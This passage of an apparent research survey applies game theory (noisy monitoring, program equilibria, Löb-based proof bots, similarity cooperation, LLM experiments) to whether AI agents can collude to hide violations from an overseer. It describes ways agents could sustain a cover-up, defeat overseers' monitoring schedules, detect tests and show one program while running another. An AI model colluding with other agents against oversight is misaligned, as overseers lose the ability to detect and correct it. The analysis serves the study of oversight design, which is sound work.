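One remedy would be for fast colluders to gather evidence over several rounds before deciding whether to punish, as if they were slow. Sannikov and Skrzypacz examine this by comparing firms that move at intervals of Δ with firms that move at intervals of 2Δ.

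If firms move every Δ, they test each round's price separately and start a price war if either of two successive prices is too low. If they move every 2Δ, they can apply one joint test to both prices and start a price war only if the two together are too low. The joint test can deter cheating equally well with fewer mistaken price wars. Suppose that cheating lowers each round's price by half a standard deviation, and that under separate tests any price more than two standard deviations below normal starts a price war. Over two rounds, separate tests lead to a price war 4.5 percent of the time when no one has cheated. With a joint test that deters cheating equally well, this happens only 2.7 percent of the time.

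Firms that can change output every Δ cannot use the joint test, however, because each of them will react to the first price before the second arrives. If the first price is high, a price war has become unlikely, so a firm can safely overproduce in the second round. If the first price is low, the firm can cut its output to avert the price war. Because it can make this cut later, it also has a reason to overproduce in the first round.

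This flexibility would benefit a single decision-maker, but it undermines collusion between two firms. Each firm expects its rival to cut output too after a low price, and so to bear part of the cost of averting the price war. A firm that cheats in the first round keeps the whole gain and shares that cost, so both firms cheat more and collusion breaks down.

The same would apply to two agents that agreed to review a noisy team score once a day but could report at any moment. An agent that saw a reassuring score at noon would have less to fear from reporting that afternoon.

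### The best speed for colluders

Collusion is impossible if the colluders react very slowly, because a cheater can profit for too long before the others respond. Under continuous noise, it is also impossible if they react very quickly, so the best reaction time Δ for the colluders lies in between.

The silence-or-report game shows the same pattern. Suppose r + λ = 0.01 per hour, as it would be if the agents had no impatience of their own and the overseer intervened every 100 hours on average. Under noisy monitoring, both agents see a continuous reading, and if one agent reports for an hour, the average reading for that hour shifts by one standard deviation. The table gives the highest average hourly payoff each agent can get if they punish jointly.

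| Reaction lag Δ | Exact monitoring | Continuous noisy monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.00 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | 2.00 | 1.51 |
| 1 hour | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 1 day | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 days | 0 | 0 |

In a numerical example by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, with an annual interest rate of 10 percent, sharing the monopoly profit would give each firm 12.5 percent more than it earns without colluding. If the firms set their output 100 times a year, collusion can add at most 1.5 percent. The numbers are invented, and a clearer signal would allow collusion at shorter lags.

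The theorem holds the interest rate fixed while Δ shrinks. For any Δ, however short, firms that are patient enough can come close to full collusion, because they can reserve punishment for extremely low prices, which are strong evidence of cheating. Agents that expected to work together undisturbed for years might therefore collude at speeds at which agents expecting an intervention within days could not.

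Colluders who see that they are too fast might agree to slow down. If each can observe the other's speed, they would choose an intermediate Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that if each chooses its speed in secret, both will choose the fastest available, since a faster firm can respond to prices as they come in, and this destroys the collusion. The same happens if firms secretly choose how often to look at prices. An agent usually can't verify how often its partner checks a score, so a mutual promise to check it rarely would be hard to rely on.

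### What restores collusion

Because the theorem needs all its conditions at once, colluders can escape it in several ways.

*The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) shows that fast players can use sudden, revealing events both to punish everyone and to shift payoffs from one player to another, but can use continuous, noisy information only to shift payoffs. Its example is a business partnership with the same payoffs as the silence-or-report table, except that a player who exploits its partner gets 4 instead of 3. If the partners learn about each other's effort from occasional costly breakdowns, they can both work hard, and patient partners lose only about 0.17 each to mistaken punishments. If they learn only from the steady revenue from many small customers, their joint payoff cannot exceed 3, although it would be 4 if both worked hard.

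These partners can sustain some cooperation under continuous noise, while the two firms can sustain none, because a firm can always produce a little more but a partner who is already shirking cannot shirk further. Only the partner who is working needs an incentive, so a reward for one no longer tempts the other. The 2007 paper finds a similar exception for firms that have reached their production capacity, if they can also pay each other.

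Each of the two agents either reports the other or stays silent. If they reacted very fast and saw only a continuous, noisy signal of the total number of reports, they could not sustain mutual silence. The result does not rule out taking turns reporting on each other, in which case the overseer would hear about one agent's violations at a time. The same calculation caps the agents' joint payoff at 2 per hour, half of what mutual silence would bring.

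Data on individuals also restore collusion, as the lysine cartel found when it began collecting each member's output. The data must show clearly which member did what. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect fast firms to gain little if each firm's signal also responds strongly to what the other firm does. A log that names the agent behind each action clearly separates the agents, and it also records actions as separate events, so agents that share such a log have good reason to react quickly.

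Slower information can help colluders too. If an independent industry survey appears at fixed intervals, firms can ignore the daily price and base punishments on the survey. A delay before prices become visible has a similar effect because it stops firms from reacting halfway through a test. An overseer who replaced a live team score with a weekly summary, hoping to tell the agents less, might therefore give them the joint test they could not otherwise use.

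It also matters whether cheating changes the noise in the signal. *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived partners. Cooperation collapses as the rounds get shorter if cheating changes only the average of a continuous signal. But if cheating also makes the signal more erratic, nearly full cooperation becomes possible, because extreme readings in either direction are then strong evidence of cheating. Fudenberg and Levine call the case where the noise stays the same a "knife-edge". If a report made the overseer's behaviour more erratic, fast agents might be able to detect the report after all.

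An intermediary can sustain collusion even when firms see only a continuous, noisy price. Waiting to judge the firms was a problem because they could tell partway through how the test was going. *The Power of Communication* (Rahman, 2014) solves this by keeping the test secret. A mediator, such as a trade association, privately tells each firm how much to produce and occasionally asks for unusually high or low output. It keeps a hidden score for each firm, based on the price and these secret instructions. On average, the score stays flat while a firm obeys and rises when it deviates. At the end of a long block of rounds, the mediator reveals its instructions, and any firm whose score is too high loses future profits.

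A firm that obeys learns nothing about its own score, so it never becomes confident enough to cheat. Because the mediator judges a whole block at once, it also seldom punishes innocent firms. Rahman shows that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full collusion in this way. The scheme fails in some markets, such as those with linear demand. In general it also cannot deter extremely small deviations, but a binary choice such as reporting has none. An orchestrator that joined the collusion could act as the mediator.

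Even a mediator cannot make up for too little information. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), a bound that covers private signals and mediators limits how large a temptation any equilibrium can overcome:

gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals in one round, and payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff per round varies in equilibrium. When information arrives at a fixed rate, halving the length of a short round roughly halves both detectability and 1 − δ, so the two changes cancel and speed alone does not loosen the bound. Speed helped in the opening example only because exact monitoring reveals a report in full, however short the round. Two agents that check a noisy score every second instead of every hour do not gain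 this advantage if the score takes days to reflect a report.

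## Agents that can read one another's code

In every arrangement described so far, an agent stays silent because its partner could punish a report later. Agents that can read each other's code before they act do not need that threat and can sustain silence in a single round, whatever δ is.

Suppose each agent submits a program to choose for it. Each program reads the other's text and then outputs either "stay silent" or "report", with the payoffs in the silence-or-report table. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither agent could do better by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz was thinking of software that acts for its users online, such as automatic bidders in auctions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, add that the program could be a prompt that a person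 writes and a language model carries out.

### Programs that recognize their copies

The simplest such program stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and reports otherwise. If both agents submit it, both programs stay silent and each agent gets 2. If one agent submits anything else, the other agent's program reports, and the agent that switched gets 0 if its own program also reports and −1 if it doesn't. Neither agent therefore gains by switching. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to papers from 1984 and 1988.

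In the repeated game, a reporter collects 3 for one round before its partner responds. Here the partner's program reads the other agent's program and responds before any report happens, so an agent that would report cannot collect the 3. The reaction lag is effectively zero. An overseer would not change either agent's incentives by announcing a last round or intervening more often.

This argument also avoids the disputed reasoning about near-duplicates, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Here, an agent that submits a different program causes its partner's program to act differently.

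Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for games of this kind, with any number of players. Program equilibria can support any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could limit it to. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. For example, one agent might always stay silent while the other reports 40 percent of the time, which gives them average payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4. The first agent accepts this because any other program would earn it at most 0.

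*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) reaches a similar result for two-player games by letting each player's commitment depend on the other's. Contracts work like this, as do shops' promises to match any competitor's price. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper, such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. In the theorem, a single set of simple commitment devices is enough to reach every payoff that a folk theorem allows. Each player can still play the original game without making a commitment, so agents could reach such a pact without anyone forcing them to bind themselves.

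The copy-recognizing program is brittle, however. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld says that a single extra space in one of the texts would make both programs defect. A harmless rewording, such as "if the texts differ, report; otherwise, stay silent", would have the same effect. Agents that can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but programs that people write separately will almost never match.

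A looser test is easy to abuse. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs checked their opponent's text for particular words. As far as Oesterheld recalls, the winning program contained those words but defected.

### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. One such program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the running example, it searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will stay silent when it faces DupocBot. If DupocBot finds a proof, it stays silent too. Otherwise it reports.

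No program can exploit DupocBot. It stays silent only after proving that the other program will stay silent too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

When two DupocBots meet, both stay silent if *k* is large enough, though this is harder to see. Each stays silent only if it finds a proof that the other will, but the other is running the same search. A proof would seem to need a proof that the other program finds a proof, and so on without end. An endless proof could not fit within *k* characters, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to report. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and around 95 percent expected both programs to report.

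The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. A proof system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for a particular statement P, then it can prove P itself.

Let P be the statement "DupocBot stays silent against DupocBot". If P had a proof within the limit, each program would find it and stay silent, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication because it follows directly from the code. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P.

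The theorem's proof avoids the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself. For two DupocBots, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, both programs stay silent."
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof. Together these give a proof that both programs stay silent.
3. The programs would find that proof and stay silent. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs stay silent. But that is exactly what Ψ asserts, so this reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ.
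4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs stay silent.

The original theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. Critch proved a bounded version in 2019. Suppose the system can prove that, for every large *k*, a proof of P within the limit set by *k* would make P true. Then a single proof establishes P for every *k* above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular *k* mostly adds the length of the number itself, about log *k* characters, so the whole proof fits within the limit once *k* is large. The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough.

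Differences in spacing or wording no longer matter much, because a proof about what a program does usually still holds after such changes. The programs can also behave randomly. In a variant by Critch and colleagues, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. With *q* = 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

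### Trusting programs and suspicious ones

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", stays silent in the running example unless it finds a proof that the other program will report. Two CupodBots with a large enough *k* report on each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as before, with P now the statement that CupodBot reports against CupodBot. When either kind of program faces a copy of itself, finding the proof it searches for makes it act as the proof predicts. CupodBot searches for a proof of reporting, and mutual reporting is the worse outcome for the agents.

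Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged in its code, which suggests an argument from symmetry. That argument was incomplete because the proof system itself might not treat the two actions alike.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture for a proof system they designed to be symmetric. The system has one symbol for each action, and its only assumption about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length.

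In the running example, DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot stays silent, while CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot reports. The two statements have the same form with the actions swapped, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would stay silent and CupodBot would report, so DupocBot would have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot reports and CupodBot stays silent.

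The result holds for every *k*, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it, so giving both programs a longer limit doesn't help the trusting one. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, but neither statement has a proof within the length limit.

Together, the three results give the following payoffs when *k* is large.

| | Other agent submits DupocBot | Other agent submits CupodBot |
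|---|---|---|
| **Submit DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Submit CupodBot** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

An agent choosing between these two programs does better with DupocBot whatever the other agent submits. If both reason this way, both stay silent. The payoffs are the same as in the original dilemma, but the suspicious choice now leads to the cover-up. An overseer may not be able to rely on mutual suspicion to keep agents from colluding if they can read each other's code.

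### Programs that run each other

Instead of using logic, a program could run the other program and copy its action. Two programs of this kind would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem by having the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise copy the other program's action.

With ε = 0.05, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. After 19 nested runs on average, one of the programs stays silent without running the other. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the one it ran, so both agents stay silent.

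In the running example, reporting gains an agent 1 whatever its partner does, and the partner's silence is worth 3 to it. An agent that submits a program that always reports gains the 1 but loses its partner's silence with probability 1 − ε. This isn't worth it when 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, which means

ε ≤ 2/3.

Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The nested runs correspond to the rounds, and 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ. The condition ε ≤ 2/3 is therefore equivalent to the condition δ ≥ 1/3 for sustaining silence in the repeated game, although the agents now act only once.

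The main advantage of this approach is that a program only has to run its partner, not understand it. Oesterheld also proves that the simulating program cooperates with DupocBot, which uses the proof-based approach. The simulating program copies DupocBot's action, so DupocBot is in much the same position as when it faces itself, and Löb's theorem applies again. Agents from different developers could therefore sustain silence even if one used proofs and the other simulation. The copy-recognizing program is an exception because it defects against both of the others.

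With three or more agents, simulation may never finish. If each program stays silent unconditionally with probability ε and otherwise runs two others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is greater than one, so the runs can multiply without end. At ε = 0.05, the probability that they ever stop is only about 5 percent.

Cooper and colleagues fix this by having each program first draw a random number that determines how many earlier steps it will simulate. The program then controls the random numbers given to the programs it simulates, so that each has fewer steps left to simulate. The simulated programs cannot detect that they are in a simulation. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the programs can avoid most of the work by storing results they have already computed.

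If all the programs can read the same random sequence, these simulations can support every folk-theorem outcome in which each player does strictly better than the worst the others could force on it. If each program has only its own random numbers, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation cannot support some outcomes that copy-recognizing programs can. A program can then defect on only some of its random draws, and the others may not all detect this at once, which matters when several players must act together to punish one. It doesn't matter in games like silence-or-report, where each player's choice changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount.

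### What a pact between programs still requires

Readable code makes mutual silence possible without ruling out mutual reporting. If both agents submit programs that always report, neither gains by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game likewise remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always plays its equilibrium action. They also list the equilibria for a set of eight programs with the same payoffs as the running example. In one group of equilibria, both players always cooperate, and each submits DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. In another group, both always defect. In the one remaining equilibrium, the players choose among several programs at random and both cooperate 61 percent of the time. The agents therefore still face the problem of equilibrium selection.

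Proof search can also require a great deal of computation. The simplest method tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs can search more efficiently. If two DupocBots began with the known proof that they cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But this shortcut works only for partners close to the expected design.

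Duclaux and colleagues found it impractical to run the searches, so they instead proved what the programs would do. LLM agents wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. That suggests capable agents could produce such proofs themselves, at least for programs as small as these.

Some outcomes remain unknown even for small programs. One program in the study searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates against DupocBot, but only because its search fails. DupocBot would cooperate in return only if it found a proof, within its own limit, that the other program's search fails, and it is not known whether such a proof exists.

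All these results assume that an agent runs the code it shows. An agent could show DupocBot's code, let its partner find the proof, and then run a program that reports. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make such swaps undetected, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game. In the running example, that means both agents report. Testing the partner's program on sample inputs does not solve this, because the program may behave differently on other inputs.

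Tennenholtz's model avoids the difficulty by having a shared computer receive both programs and run them. AI agents would need something equivalent. The overseer, or a company the overseer pays, usually controls the machines that agents run on, so without the overseer's help, agents might struggle to get trustworthy proof of what is running.

The overseer may also be able to read the code. A copy-recognizing program contains the whole pact in its text, so an overseer who reads it can discover the pact before either agent acts. An overseer who sees only behaviour has much less evidence, because both agents stay silent, with no punishments and perhaps no messages. Code that only the agents can read helps them monitor each other but doesn't help the overseer.

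The most serious limit for today's AI agents is that it is very hard to prove anything about how a large neural network will behave. An LLM agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a reader with a copy of them cannot follow their logic as they could a short program's. Cooper and colleagues say that proofs about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. DupocBot would find no proof and would report, even if the network was going to stay silent.

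An agent with access to its partner's model and instructions could run a copy to predict what the partner will do, without needing a proof. The copy would have to receive the same information as the real partner and be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise the copy could stay silent while the real partner reports. LLM agents might also write short, readable programs to make the decision, but they would again have to show that the programs actually control what they do.

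Agents might not need proofs if they can form reliable beliefs about each other by other means. Filan regards the proof-based programs as a model of this situation, but is unsure whether anything like Löb's theorem holds there. Critch and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that agents mainly need to be able to reason about how they reach beliefs and what resources that reasoning takes, and they expect highly general reasoners to have this ability. In practice, such agents would probably have only partial information about each other's programs.

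## How much transparency is needed: models of partial information

Agents usually know something about each other even when they cannot read each other's code. An agent may know that its partner runs on the same model, or it may have seen its partner's answers to some test questions. In theory, agents can maintain a pact of silence with very little information about each other, as long as an agent cannot change its behaviour without changing what its partner sees.

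### Cooperation based on similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models two programs that each receive a single number measuring how different they are from each other. In the paper's simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

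Suppose both agents in the silence-or-report game choose a threshold of 1. The gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always stay silent. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, the number each agent receives rises by 0.1 on average. The agent that lowered its threshold now reports 20 percent of the time, and its partner reports 10 percent of the time. An agent gains 1 by reporting and loses 3 when its partner reports. The agent that lowered its threshold therefore gains 0.2 and loses 0.3 on average, so the change isn't worth making.

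How often the agents can stay silent depends on the shape of the noise. If it follows a bell curve, very high readings occasionally occur even between identical programs, and the agents cannot stay silent all the time. With the payoffs used here, each can still stay silent about 95 percent of the time. If a partner's silence were worth only twice the gain from reporting, the limit would be 50 percent.

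Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player more than the other could force it down to, some measure of the difference between their programs supports that outcome in equilibrium, even if the measure takes only two values. A single number can thus support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. However, the measure may have to be tailored to the outcome. More natural measures treat both players alike and rate no program as more similar to a given program than an exact copy of it. Under these two conditions and one more, the best equilibrium in a game like silence-or-report gives both players the same payoff. This rules out lopsided pacts, which makes it easier for the agents to select an equilibrium.

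Agents may still fail to find such an equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual defection scores −5 and mutual cooperation −1. The networks took turns adapting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting. Cooperating only with similar programs helps a network only if its partner does the same, so a network gains nothing by being the first to learn it. When the researchers first trained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 runs was about −2.8.

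### Beliefs and caution

Duclaux and colleagues give each program richer information, in the form of a belief about its partner. The belief lists the programs the partner might be running, with a probability for each. The system's designer decides how the belief depends on the partner's actual program. If every partner produces the same belief, the agents are back in the original game. If the belief always names the right program with certainty, the agents can in effect read each other's code.

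For each candidate it might be facing, the program works out whether it would stay silent if it were certain to be facing that one. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates with which it would stay silent, and it stays silent if the total is at least α, a caution parameter.

DupocBot stays silent only if it can prove that its partner will. Suppose it assigns a 50 percent chance to its partner being a copy of itself, 35 percent to a program that is always silent and 15 percent to one that always reports. The first two stay silent, and their chances add up to 85 percent, so DupocBot stays silent if the threshold α is 0.8 and reports if it is 0.9. At α = 0.8, a partner that always reports could exploit DupocBot, which no program could do if DupocBot could read its code.

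### Changes that a partner cannot see

Partial information can also be worthless to colluders. The theorem by Duclaux and colleagues about undetected swaps, which rules out a pact when agents can show one program and run another, covers this case too. A player has undetectable deviations if two things hold for every program it might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action it might want to take:

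- Some other program would take that action on receiving that belief.
- The partner receives the same information about both programs.

If this is true of both players, only the pure equilibria of the original game remain.

Suppose two agents have a pact of silence, and one of them swaps its program for another that looks the same to its partner but reports. The partner's program receives the same belief as before, so it stays silent, and the agent that swapped gets 3 instead of 2. The pact was therefore not an equilibrium.

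In the silence-or-report game, both agents report in every pure equilibrium if even one of them can deviate undetected. That agent reports because nothing its partner does can depend on whether it reports. The partner then reports too, since it would get −1 by staying silent and at least 0 by reporting. To prevent a pact by hiding information, an overseer would need to hide only one agent from the other.

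The theorem suggests that knowing which model a partner runs on is not always useful. If hidden instructions can make the same model either report or stay silent, the other agent can't predict from the model's name which it will do. But the theorem assumes players can choose freely among programs. If every copy of a model tended to stay silent whatever its instructions, the name alone would be good evidence that a partner would stay silent.

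Duclaux and colleagues apply the theorem to black-box testing, in which an agent sees only how its partner's program responds to test inputs. Such testing deters betrayal only if the partner cannot tell the real interaction from a test. Many language models can tell the two apart to some extent. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of ordinary use and asked them which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The models were answering a direct question, so the results don't show how often they would notice a test unprompted or act on it.

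An agent that sometimes mistakes tests for real interactions might not gain by cheating on a pact. Suppose it cheats by reporting whenever it thinks the interaction is real. It recognizes the real interaction 90 percent of the time and mistakes a test for it 10 percent of the time. It gains 1 if it reports in the real interaction and loses 3 if its partner catches it in a test and reports. If the partner runs one test, the agent's expected gain from cheating is 0.9 and its expected loss is 0.3. If the partner runs four tests and the agent's mistakes are independent, the partner catches it 34 percent of the time, and the expected loss rises to 1.03, more than the expected gain. Agents that could test one another often and in varied ways might therefore sustain a pact.

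Researchers usually worry about this ability because it makes an overseer's tests less reliable. Among colluders, however, it would improve safety by giving them less reason to trust each other.

### Transparency thresholds in a game with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also computed how much information a pact needs when players choose from the eight programs whose equilibria they listed for readable code. The payoffs are again those in the silence-or-report table. One program is always silent and another always reports. Two others, DupocBot and the more trusting CupodBot, search for proofs. The remaining four simulate their partner to see how it treats simple programs. One of these four copies whatever its partner does to the program that is always silent.

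A program's belief gives the most weight to candidates that resemble its actual partner. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. Behavioural signals compare what two programs do against each of the eight, while code-similarity signals compare the structure of their source code. The researchers made the beliefs more or less concentrated and varied the transparency level *t* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They define it as

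*t* = 1 − (average uncertainty after the signal)/(uncertainty before the signal).

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. Narrowing the list to four equally likely programs would remove 1 bit, for a level of 0.33, and narrowing it to two would remove 2 bits, for a level of 0.67.

At α = 0.8 with behavioural signals, both agents report in every equilibrium at level 0.47. At 0.48 and every higher level, there is an equilibrium in which both always stay silent. The table shows the lowest level at which full silence is sustainable.

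| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Code similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The jump is abrupt partly because each program applies a cutoff, so a tiny change in its belief can reverse its action. More cautious programs need more information. At α = 1 they need full transparency, because with anything less they assign every candidate at least a small probability.

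Which kind of signal is better for the colluders depends on α. They need less transparency with code similarity when α is 0.7 or less, and less with behavioural signals when α is 0.8 or 0.9. Two signals that remove the same amount of uncertainty can distinguish different pairs of programs, and a pact depends on distinguishing programs that would keep it from programs that would not.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

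Mutual reporting remains an equilibrium at every transparency level. To study which equilibrium would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. Programs in a large population meet at random, and those that earn more than average become more common:

growth rate of a program's share = its expected payoff − the population's average payoff.

At full transparency, 1,000 populations started from random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full silence. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside the program that is always silent and the one that copies how its partner treats it.

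Silence can spread in a population where some agents use DupocBot and the rest always report. Agents that always report get 0 in every encounter. Agents using DupocBot also get 0 against those agents but get 2 against each other, so DupocBot spreads however rare it is at first. Reading a partner's code removes the risk of staying silent with one that reports. In the repeated game, an agent that starts out silent loses 1 if its partner reports, so it needs some confidence in that partner.

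Under partial transparency, every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full silence. Almost all populations below it ended in mutual reporting. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where the mix of programs kept cycling and both agents stayed silent about 20 percent of the time.

Training might select among AI agents in a similar way if developers keep whatever scores well. But the simulated populations all contained DupocBot from the start, so the simulations are better evidence about whether such programs would spread than about whether they would arise. The neural networks that Oesterheld and colleagues trained had to discover conditional cooperation, and they didn't discover it from random starting points.

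### Does more transparency always help colluders?

Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more collusion, and they expect the same of advanced language models. However, their thresholds come from a set of eight programs that they picked themselves. They also tested sets of seven, ten and twelve programs at full transparency. Every population again reached full silence with the sets of seven and twelve. With the set of ten, which included a program designed to report on DupocBot and stay silent with everyone else, 97.5 percent of populations did.

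These checks support the result at full transparency, but not the exact thresholds. A level of 0.48 means that an agent has lost 48 percent of its uncertainty about which of eight equally likely programs it faces, but a real agent could be running any of a vast number. A larger library could also contain pairs of programs that give the partner the same information but take opposite actions. If every program belonged to such a pair, the theorem on undetectable deviations would rule out a pact, however much else the partner could see.

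The single threshold also depends on whether DupocBot can prove, within its length limit, that a search fails, which is an unsolved question. The thresholds in the table assume that it can't. If it can, it stays silent with two of the simulating programs. Full silence then still emerges at high transparency, but more cautious programs can also sustain it in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where they can't. An overseer who reduced transparency could then move agents from a gap into a range where they could collude.

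Duclaux and colleagues have not proved that more transparency always makes at least as much cooperation sustainable. More information can help a program detect a hostile partner, but it also changes the beliefs that all programs receive and so may change what they do. Their main results include a small reversal at α = 0.9, where equilibria with some mutual silence exist at transparency levels from 0.34 to 0.37, then disappear until 0.66.

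Related models contain clearer exceptions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. In one example, when simulation is unavailable, the two players collaborate and one of them doesn't try to guess a password. Both would prefer the payoff given up to be too large for simulation to be worthwhile, since a small loss would put the collaboration at risk.

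Another exception arises when one player sees its partner's move before choosing its own. A theorem in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers the case where the partner can simulate the informed player but cannot predict its random choices. The informed player can threaten to respond harshly to every move except one, which pushes the partner down to the payoff it could have guaranteed itself anyway. The partner then has no reason to simulate, and cooperation based on simulation breaks down.

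### From small programs to language models

The programs in these models are short and chosen from a list, whereas neural networks have many adjustable parameters. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, t Napel and Müller adapt the theory so that each player chooses a set of parameters and its behaviour depends on everyone's parameters. They prove that equilibria exist under some basic conditions, which is a step towards models of learned systems.

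*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how language models respond to information about similarity. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated once the score reached some point between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100 percent. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten answers.

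Many of the models reasoned that a similar agent would probably choose as they did. Kundu and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium concept. Let *b* be the probability that a partner would change its action in the same way as the agent does. In the silence-or-report game, reporting gains the agent 1 but loses it a silence worth 3 with probability *b*, so staying silent is at least as good when

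3*b* ≥ 1, or *b* ≥ 1/3.

This has the same form as the condition on δ in the repeated game, but it relies on the disputed idea that an agent's own choice is evidence about its partner's. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute because, in their model, changing a program changes the number its partner sees. For the payoffs Kundu and colleagues used, cooperation requires *b* to be above 1/2, so the six models generally cooperated only at somewhat higher similarity than the theory requires.

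Knowing that a partner is a copy may help only with some kinds of pact. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that some models could use this knowledge in games that reward matching choices, but not in games where the two copies had to act differently. Mutual silence requires matching choices, but taking turns reporting would require the copies to decide which goes first.

Models may also cooperate without good evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when Kundu and colleagues told them the scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. Models also tended to judge one another as highly similar after reading one another's reasoning, even on a difficult exam where their answers often disagreed. An overseer therefore cannot treat the transparency thresholds as a safe limit, because agents that overestimate their similarity might stay silent together even when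 they know too little about each other to sustain a pact in equilibrium.

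## Experiments with people on speed and observability

In theory, faster reactions make collusion easier to sustain when agents see one another's actions exactly, but can make it harder when they see only a noisy signal. Economists have tested both predictions in laboratory experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums. Speed had a large effect when players saw each other's actions exactly, but its effect was hard to detect when the signal was noisy. In the noisy case, a two-minute conversation beforehand had a much larger effect than speed.

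### Fast reactions with exact monitoring

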